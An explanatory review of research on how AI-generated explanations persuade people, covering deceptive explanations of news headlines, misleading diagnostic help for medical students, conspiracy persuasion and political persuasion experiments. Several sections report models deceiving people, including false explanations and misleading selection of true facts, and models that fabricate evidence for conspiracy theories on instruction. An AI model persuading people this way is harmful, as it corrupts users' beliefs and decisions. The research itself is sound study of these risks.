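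Language models can make bad advice harder to spot because their explanations for wrong answers can look as good as those for right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well a model had justified its answers. When the model gave an explanation without sources, the average rating was 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for incorrect ones. Those participants would have needed to check the claims against something outside the explanation to find the mistakes.

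## Are false explanations more convincing than honest ones?

In one large experiment, explanations for wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more than explanations for right ones. But wrong verdicts also changed beliefs more than right ones when neither came with an explanation, so false reasons account for only part of the difference. Another part probably comes from people's initial beliefs, since someone who already doubts a false headline can't doubt it much more.

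The answer also depends on whether "more convincing" means that a false explanation changes beliefs more than an honest one, gets higher credibility ratings, or leads to more wrong decisions. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* rated the justifications for correct and incorrect answers almost identically, so false explanations had no advantage in credibility there. The experiments below mostly measured changes in belief or wrong decisions. They tested people who judged alone, so they don't show what a group would decide.

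### Belief in false headlines and disbelief in true ones

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could revise their answer. About half saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", and the others also saw a reason. Everyone received some right and some wrong verdicts.

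The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, by having it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for each headline. They generated five explanations for each side, used software to pick the ones that stayed closest to the headline with the least repetition, and checked the results by hand. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one explanation for the right verdict and one for the wrong verdict, which the researchers called honest and deceptive, respectively. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

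One true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The honest explanation was that he had been in Poland in March. The deceptive one was that he had visited troops only in Germany, never in Poland.

The coefficients in the paper's main regression give these average ratings after the advice:

| Headline | AI's verdict | Verdict only | Verdict with explanation | Difference |
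|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Right ("false") | 1.68 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| False | Wrong ("true") | 2.39 | 2.64 | +0.25 |
| True | Right ("true") | 3.62 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| True | Wrong ("false") | 2.61 | 2.36 | −0.25 |

Wrong verdicts had a large effect even when they came without an explanation. Compared with right verdicts, they raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding deceptive explanations moved beliefs about both kinds of headline another quarter of a point in the wrong direction.

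The paper reports much larger coefficients for true headlines, −1.72 for wrong verdicts alone and −0.72 for adding an explanation. These are interaction terms, which measure how the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. The effect of a wrong verdict alone on a true headline is therefore the effect on false headlines plus the interaction term, or 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01.

A quarter of a point is small on this scale, but it was enough to reverse which headlines people found more believable. After wrong verdicts without explanations, people still rated true headlines above false ones (2.61 to 2.39), but when the wrong verdicts came with explanations, they rated false headlines higher (2.64 to 2.36). These are averages over many headlines, so they don't show how often the majority was wrong about a particular one.

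Danry and colleagues compared deceptive explanations with honest ones by measuring how far each rating moved in either direction. Ratings of false headlines moved by 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. Ratings of true headlines moved by 0.94 and 0.54, respectively. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison. The paper's table labels the two sets of results as headlines and trivia, while the text describes them as true and false headlines. The text seems to be right, because the two sets together contain 6,000 ratings, exactly the number that the 300 people who saw explanations gave for headlines.

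People who trusted AI more were more influenced by wrong verdicts, and this effect was about as strong with explanations as without them. In the 2023 health experiment, by contrast, trust predicted opinion change less well among people who read plausible explanations. People who did better on a short test of whether they stop to question an intuitive answer were not significantly better protected.

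People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest this was due to overconfidence. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's advice, so the explanation may have made them feel well informed.

### Why the preprint had twice as many participants

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations. It pools the 589 people who rated headlines with a separate group of 610 who rated trivia statements. These add up to 1,199, so one of the preprint's totals is slightly off. The 2025 version counts only the headline group in its abstract and does not explain why, although its regression tables still include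 the trivia results.

Explanations made no significant difference to belief in trivia. Wrong verdicts without explanations changed belief even more than they had for headlines, raising belief in false trivia by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true trivia by 1.38. Adding a deceptive explanation changed belief in false trivia by only 0.01 points and lowered belief in true trivia by another 0.18, which could be chance. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading.

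Some of the trivia items may also be wrong. The preprint lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange. If the researchers scored the answers this way, participants who believed the "deceptive" explanation of this item were right. One such item would not change the result much, but it raises doubts about how carefully the researchers checked the others.

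### What logical validity changed

The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. If a valid explanation is true, the verdict must be right. For instance, if Biden had never visited troops in Poland, the headline about his visit would have to be false. An invalid explanation can be true even when the verdict is wrong. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the organisation was launching a national bus tour, which it could do without holding the event.

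People rated false headlines 0.23 points less believable when the deceptive explanation was invalid. The paper's coefficient of −0.35 is another interaction term, not the difference in ratings. On true headlines, validity made almost no difference (0.02 points). Danry and colleagues conclude that people can notice when a reason fails to support a verdict, so training in logic might help.

The evidence for this is thin. Judging by the share of ratings, about 11 of the 28 headlines were false, so the comparison rests on only about 11 explanations. The headlines with invalid explanations may also have been harder to believe in the first place. One was about Michelle Obama filing for divorce after a shocking revelation, which readers had good reason to doubt regardless of the AI's explanation.

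The paper also describes the analysis inconsistently. According to the text, the analysis used only ratings from people who saw explanations. But the table lists 11,780 observations, which is every headline rating in the experiment, and about half of those came from people who saw no explanation. If the table is correct, part of the 0.23-point difference must come from the headlines.

In a related analysis in the preprint, GPT-4 estimated how strongly the public would think each explanation supported its verdict. Deceptive explanations with higher estimates changed beliefs more, for both true and false headlines. How true the individual statements sounded did not predict a significant change. Both results fit the idea that readers respond to the connection between a reason and a verdict, but the estimates came from GPT-4, and no readers confirmed them.

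Readers can't detect a well-constructed lie by checking whether its logic is valid. The claim that Biden had never visited troops in Poland, for example, has no logical flaw, so a reader can tell it is false only by knowing or looking up what happened.

### Do false explanations cause more wrong decisions?

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions in a randomised trial of 111 medical students who had little experience of diagnosis. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, taken from the American medical licensing exam. One group had no help from a language model, another had reliable help, and a third had flawed help that sounded authoritative.

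Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate than the group without help. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, even though the researchers had verified that they were medically correct. Teng and colleagues conclude that plausible falsehoods harm novices more than correct guidance helps them.

Correct and misleading explanations both made students more confident. EndoAI (2026) reports average confidence of 1.42 out of 3 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Students who read correct explanations were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Those who read misleading explanations were about equally sure of both, so their confidence didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A group of these students would gain nothing by giving extra weight to its most confident members.

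The trial can't show that the reasons caused the harm, because its comparison group had no AI help. Students in the misleading group may have been following the wrong answer as much as the argument for it. The trial also found no significant gain from correct explanations, but with about 37 students in each group, if the groups were equal in size, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The study of medical images published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found a similar imbalance among lay people. One of the researchers says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis, and people with more clinical experience were harder to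 mislead.

Wrong advice can lower accuracy more than right advice raises it, even when the explanations for both are equally persuasive. Suppose that lay people are right 60% of the time on their own, and that explained advice converts one in three of the people who disagree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Right advice then converts a third of the 40% who were wrong, a gain of about 13 percentage points. Wrong advice converts a third of the 60% who were right, a loss of 20 points. The 60% is invented, but with it, equally persuasive explanations can produce almost exactly the imbalance that the study found.

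In the same study, people often judged vague or generic reasons to be more convincing, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. A vague reason may be easier to believe than a specific one because it contains few details that could turn out to be wrong, even though it gives the reader less to check.

### Arguments for both sides

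An adviser could instead give people the arguments for both answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, where 80 people checked factual claims. People worked faster with a language model's explanations than with search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong.

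The researchers then had the model explain both why each claim might be true and why it might be false. People who saw both arguments were less likely to repeat the model's mistakes, but they also got less help than a correct one-sided explanation would have given them, and they did no better than people with search results. Readers of both arguments still have to work out which one is true, and search results at least give them a source other than the model.

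The exchange may be worthwhile for a large crowd that is usually right. Such a crowd gains little from right advice and can lose a lot from persuasive wrong advice, as in the illustrative vote among 101 people. An individual who is often wrong without advice has more to lose by giving up good one-sided advice.

### What people learn from false reasons

False explanations can do harm even when the AI's answer is right, because people may remember them and use them later. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 Americans to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six buildings alone, then twelve with or without an AI's help, then six more alone. The AI, GPT-4o, gave the right style every time.

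One group saw explanations that described features of the wrong style. These mentioned only things visible in the photograph, so looking at it did not reveal the mistake. At the end, participants described the three styles in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for accuracy. Its scores agreed well with two people's scores.

| Group (40 people each) | Correct with the AI | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
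|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Verdict only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Verdict with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Verdict with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones. The AI's verdict was always right, so the people given incorrect explanations must have rejected it more often.

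Baer and colleagues' main test did not support the claim in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. People who had read incorrect explanations scored nine points lower than people who had read correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored only two points lower than people who had seen verdicts without explanations. The group given incorrect explanations had also improved by about 11 points since the first six buildings, compared with about 14 in the other two groups with AI.

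The harm showed more clearly in the written descriptions, where people given incorrect explanations described the styles significantly less accurately than people given only verdicts. They also scored lower than the other two groups, though those differences could be due to chance. They may have learned to recognise an Art Deco building while picking up a false idea of what makes it Art Deco. In a group discussion, someone who reached the right answer this way could pass the false reason on to the others.

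### Why might falsehood have an advantage?

A liar can choose any detail that supports the verdict, while an honest adviser has to work with the facts. This may have made the deceptive explanations more convincing in the headline experiment. For example, the false claim that Biden had never visited troops in Poland would settle the question if true, while the true statement that he had been in Poland in March does not mention troops.

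To test whether false details are more persuasive in themselves, researchers need to compare invented and accurate reasons for the same verdict. The headline experiment could not do this because each verdict had only one explanation. The building experiment did make the comparison, and false reasons made people less likely to follow correct advice. In the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, false sentences made no significant difference. Neither result supports the idea that false details are more persuasive. But in both experiments, the researchers wrote or requested wrong explanations without looking for the most persuasive ones.

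The honest explanations in the headline experiment were also weak. One described Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's deputy secretary-general when he was its secretary-general, and another referred to Biden's approval rating as the vice president's. A careful fact-checker would have written better ones. The result therefore shows that GPT-3 was more persuasive when arguing for wrong verdicts than for right ones. A more capable model might narrow or widen the gap.

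Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may explain the difference, since earlier research found that these help false news spread. Their experiment can't test this because they did not measure how novel or emotional readers found the explanations. The results also fit the idea poorly. Beliefs moved most when the AI called true headlines false, often with an unexciting flat denial, such as that NATO had not issued the statement in question. Invented trivia should also have been novel, yet deceptive explanations added little to the effect of wrong verdicts on trivia.

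The headline experiment provides better evidence about how much room people had to move. If nearly all the movement was towards the AI's verdict, the ratings imply that false headlines started at about 2.0 and true ones at about 3.3. The honest and deceptive results give almost the same starting points, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable. It is then possible to compare the actual movement with the most that the scale allowed:

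| Headline | Explanation | Room to move towards the verdict | Average movement | Share of the room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Honest | 1.0 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False | Deceptive | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |
| True | Honest | 1.7 | 0.54 | 32% |
| True | Deceptive | 2.3 | 0.94 | 41% |

On false headlines, deceptive explanations have no advantage when movement is measured as a share of the room left on the scale. People started near the bottom, and honest explanations moved them proportionally further than deceptive ones. On true headlines, deceptive explanations still moved people more, so a lack of room can't explain the whole effect. These figures are rough because they are calculated as if everyone in each set of ratings had started at the average. The researchers recorded every first rating, so they could make a better comparison using only people who started near the middle of the scale.

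Comparing these results with the group that saw only verdicts separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the verdicts. On true headlines, deceptive explanations moved people 0.40 points further than honest ones. Explanations added 0.25 points to the effect of wrong verdicts and 0.15 to the effect of right ones, so they account for only 0.10 of that gap. The other 0.30 must come from the verdicts. Perhaps it is easier to make people doubt a true headline than to make them surer of it.

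On false headlines, explanations account for more of the gap, about 0.18 of the 0.29 points. However, honest explanations had the least room to lower the average here, because a bare statement that the headline was false had already brought it down to 1.68, and the minimum was 1.

In the 2023 health experiment, plausible explanations had almost the same effect on how many people changed sides when the verdict was wrong as when it was right. This effect was still enough to reverse three correct group judgements.

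## What does reasoning add to the persuasive effect of a bare claim?

Reasons make a claim more persuasive mainly by supplying evidence, or statements that look like evidence. When researchers stopped a chatbot from citing facts, it no longer changed people's minds. False statements presented as facts can also persuade. In most of the experiments below, it made little difference whether people thought the author was an AI or a human expert, and adapting the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point to its effect. Most of the change in people's political opinions fades within months.

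Few of these experiments included a group that got only a verdict. The 2023 health experiment did, and plausible explanations moved people further than bare verdicts did. The experiments in this section help show which part of an explanation has that effect. They all measured individuals, most of whom read a message or talked to a chatbot alone.

### Five routes to a changed mind

An adviser can influence people through its authority, the evidence it states, the form of its argument, tailoring to the individual, and replies to objections. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot combines all five, so researchers try to change one and keep the others the same:

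| Route | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Authority | The same text, attributed to different authors |
| Evidence | The same persuader, with and without facts |
| Form of argument | The same goal, pursued with different rhetorical strategies |
| Tailoring | The same persuader, with and without information about the listener |
| Replies to objections | A conversation and a single fixed message |

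Studies never completely separate the effect of one feature from the effects of others. For example, a chatbot that tells stories will probably state fewer facts, and a conversation usually contains more text than a single message.

### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had generated it, some that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the human label moved about one point further than people who saw the AI label, which could easily be chance. Opinions moved almost the same amount with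 the AI label as with no label, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

The experiment could have missed an effect of a point or two. Everybody also got a full argument, so the experiment can't show how much the author would matter if people had only a verdict. Sergeeva and colleagues suggested that people who get no reasons have only the adviser's reputation to go on. If so, authority should matter more with bare advice than it did here.

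Labels made little difference in conversation either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it. Participants lost about the same amount of confidence in the belief whether the researchers had introduced the chatbot as an AI or as an "expert". Giving it a more human style made no difference. Some people realised the "expert" was an AI, but at least 45% of those who expected an expert wrote comments showing they thought they had talked to a human.

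Other studies did find an effect. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the study's 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and belief fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human. A reputation for bias also seems to make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people given the stronger of two treatments were less likely to call the model persuasive and trusted chatbots slightly less overall.

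Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which a label on a post with an AI-generated image lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An AI-generated picture of a flood is not evidence that the flood happened, so the label removes the reason to believe the claim. A label doesn't weaken an argument about student-athletes in the same way, because the argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it.

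### Persuasion without facts

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against their own version of it. Their belief fell by about 20%. This was unexpected because many psychologists thought that such beliefs meet emotional needs and so resist counterevidence.

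The conversations could have worked through any of the five routes. To find out which mattered, *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The chatbot still reduced belief when it was concise, when people knew that it wanted to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when it tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's rational, evidence-based approach.

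That failure is the closest these conversations come to testing a bare claim, and it seems to conflict with the health experiment, where bare verdicts did change people's judgements. Participants' starting points may explain the difference. People who believe a conspiracy theory usually have reasons for believing it, and an adviser who offers no evidence doesn't address those reasons. Few people have thought about whether coughing can stop a heart attack, so a bare verdict may be the only information they have.

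### Facts, style and tailoring in political argument

The largest set of experiments concerns politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing their final agreement with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

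Researchers randomly assigned AI models one of eight persuasion strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. All the other strategies, including storytelling, were less effective than facts. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. In the prediction experiment by Marusich and colleagues, more persuasive wording had little effect.

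Models were generally more persuasive in conditions where they made more checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions in the three experiments. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else that changed with the instructions could explain part of the association.

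Tailoring arguments to the participant made them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age, gender and party. This made the models 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no method added more than a point. However, models without this information could still respond to what the participant wrote, so the comparison measures only the effect of knowing more about the participant from the start.

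Larger models were more persuasive, but later training could matter more than size. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most, and had the chatbot send that one. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised the effect of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. So an organisation that can't afford to build a leading model could still build a persuasive one.

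The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it concentrated on facts and 78% of the time when it used another strategy. It was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Choosing the most persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

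The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it didn't become more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The full set of conversations provides better evidence. Inaccurate claims had no detectable advantage there once the researchers took the total number of claims into account.

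### Replies, questions and the case for the other side

A conversation lets the adviser answer objections, which a fixed explanation can't do. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations averaging seven turns with 200-word messages by the same models. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Some of this difference may come from the additional facts in a longer exchange rather than from answering objections.

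A conversation also lets people question the adviser. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this with questions that most people can't answer, on medicine, two areas of law, and the invented language Lojban. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, discussed them with a language model, and answered again. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had obtained the model's own answers beforehand, and three of the four were correct.

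The experiment tested whether people defer less to a model when they have seen the case for each side. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Everybody could ask for reasons while chatting, so the experiment didn't compare reasons with no reasons. Participants who read the arguments beforehand did defer less. The researchers measured movement in log odds, and by their averages, a participant who began undecided would finish about 74% sure of the model's answer after reading the arguments, compared with about 83% without them.

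Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. A participant who always copied the model's original answer would have scored 75%. Si, Goyal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave people arguments for and against factual claims.

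Participants resisted the model in 72 cases where its original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants found contradictions by questioning the model or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Readers can't question a fixed explanation in this way, though questioners would also find fewer contradictions in a more consistent model's answers.

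A second experiment gave 106 paid freelancers more time and access to outside sources. Each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. On this account, people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. It's also possible that the sources were misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

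Half the freelancers also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, no better than those without the list, who scored 74%. Ten other people who did the research without any AI answer also scored 73%.

### Is AI more persuasive than people?

On average, studies find no difference in persuasiveness between messages written by language models and by humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling and colleagues, 2025) puts the models' advantage at 0.02 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an average difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an older review of 121 experiments that also found AI and human communicators about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI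 was worse at changing people's intentions.

Newer models do much better in live conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants chatted by text with an AI or a human about a policy, without learning which it was. The AI was one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and concentrated on facts. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to champion debaters, and most could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

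| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
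| AI | Instructions to use facts | About 13 to 14 |

The coaching tool showed debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had changed people's views and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Without this restriction, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restriction also reduced the AI's factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so we can't tell from this result which mattered most. In a separate analysis, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion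 better than the number of words.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

The effect would be large enough to reverse many votes. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. By the formula used earlier for wrong advice, the AI's rate would overturn a majority of up to 96%, and the human rates majorities of up to roughly 66% to 76%. This calculation probably overstates the persuaders' effect, because some people would have changed sides anyway and a view held by 96% of people is probably harder to shift. The debaters had also chosen the issues they expected to argue best.

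### The same method can argue for a falsehood

If people respond to facts they can't check, a model should also be able to persuade them of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it. Both kinds of argument were therefore tested on people who were unsure, which avoids comparing committed believers with committed sceptics.

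The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar changes. However, arguments against a theory caused more very large changes. In the first experiment, they moved 16% of the people who heard them by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

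Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the gain in belief to 4.6 points and left the model's ability to argue against conspiracies largely intact. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. But belief still rose on average, even though only 6% of the claims supporting the conspiracies were clearly false. Costello and colleagues think the model misled people with true statements by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a problem that checking each sentence would not reveal.

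When the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. This suggests that authority still matters when the adviser gives plenty of evidence. People who trust an adviser may be more willing to accept its facts without checking them.

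Correcting the false claims in a second conversation worked well, and people ended up believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. But they heard the rebuttal immediately and were told that the experiment had misled them, and both are rare outside a laboratory.

### Ratings, lasting change and action

A change in someone's rating may not last. In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When researchers contacted people from the 2026 experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

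The reduction in conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 experiment lasted at least two months. Perhaps a correction lasts longer than a change of political opinion because people remember the fact that convinced them. But the follow-up times also differed between studies, so we can't tell whether the topic made the difference. For a vote, timing matters as much as the size of the effect, because an explanation that has its full effect on a group voting straight after reading it may have almost none ten months later.

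A changed belief also doesn't always lead to action. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share the post. After arguments against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points. After arguments in favour from Claude or Grok, it rose by about nine points, which could be chance, although private belief had risen by more than 20 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, but their private beliefs would still matter in a secret ballot.

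Donations are a firmer test because they cost people money. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants chatted with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral chat, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

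The AI used concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants also rated it higher than the canvassers for emotional appeal and for getting them to plan and commit to giving, so we can't credit the result to evidence alone. The sums were small, and the canvassers had to persuade strangers by typing. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave.

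### Why political attitudes and factual judgements may differ

Most of the evidence that adding claims increases persuasion concerns opinions about policies, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. No single fact settles that question, so each new consideration can move someone a little further. But a factual question, such as whether the Suez Canal opened before the Panama Canal, can be settled by the two dates, and another 20 claims would add little. For factual questions, the number of claims may therefore matter less, and the quality of the best claim may matter more.

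People may also weigh evidence differently on policy questions than on factual ones. Opinions about policy depend partly on values, so two people can accept the same facts and still disagree. On a factual question, someone who accepts decisive evidence against their answer has to change it, which could explain why some people abandoned a conspiracy theory almost completely. Because a policy opinion can't be right or wrong in the way a diagnosis can, researchers can measure how far an adviser moves it, but not whether people follow good advice more often than bad.

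The persuasive effect also varies among factual questions. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, the conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 10 points and in other poorly supported claims by about 5. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations changed belief in news headlines more than belief in trivia.

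## Does discussion or independent voting protect a group from wrong AI advice?

Neither discussion nor independent voting reliably protects a group from wrong AI advice. Discussion helps most when a member with the right answer can prove it to the others, which isn't possible for many of the questions people ask an AI adviser. Independent voting stops a persuasive wrong explanation from spreading only if people vote before they read it, and it doesn't correct mistakes they already share. In the best-tested way of keeping judgements separate, a person and an AI each make a judgement, and a second person decides when they disagree. This is more accurate overall than ordinary AI advice, but less accurate when the AI is wrong.

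### When one good argument is enough

The case for discussion is strongest when someone can demonstrate the right answer. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents. Someone who sees that it costs 5 cents can show the others that $0.05 and $1.05 add up to $1.10, and anyone who follows the sum has to agree. Trouche, Sander and Mercier argued in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014) that on such problems, one member with a good argument can convince the rest.

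An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of solving a problem alone. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 16% of the time. If they discuss the problem and anyone who finds the answer always convinces the others, the group is right 83% of the time. Now suppose they all read a wrong AI explanation that lowers each person's chance to 10%. The majority vote is then right about 1% of the time, but the group is still right 41% of the time if it discusses the problem.

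This calculation assumes that the right argument still beats the AI's argument in discussion, which critics of discussion can reasonably doubt. Without an AI, a member who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong has only a hunch to offer. When the AI gives a plausible wrong explanation, everyone on the wrong side can repeat it, and it is probably better worded than anything they could improvise.

A persuasive speaker has little influence on the bat-and-ball problem because members can check the answer with arithmetic. But a member who rightly doubts that coughing can stop a heart attack usually has no proof to offer against a fluent explanation of how coughing keeps blood moving. In the political experiments, chatbots that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive, so the member with more to say may also win the discussion about coughing.

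### Groups that discuss AI advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang and colleagues asked groups and individuals to assess, with an AI's help, the risk that defendants would reoffend. Groups over-relied on the AI more than individuals did and were not necessarily more accurate, according to Salimzadeh and Gadiraju's summary in *When in Doubt!* (2024). Discussion should help least on questions like this one, because no group member can demonstrate whether a defendant will reoffend.

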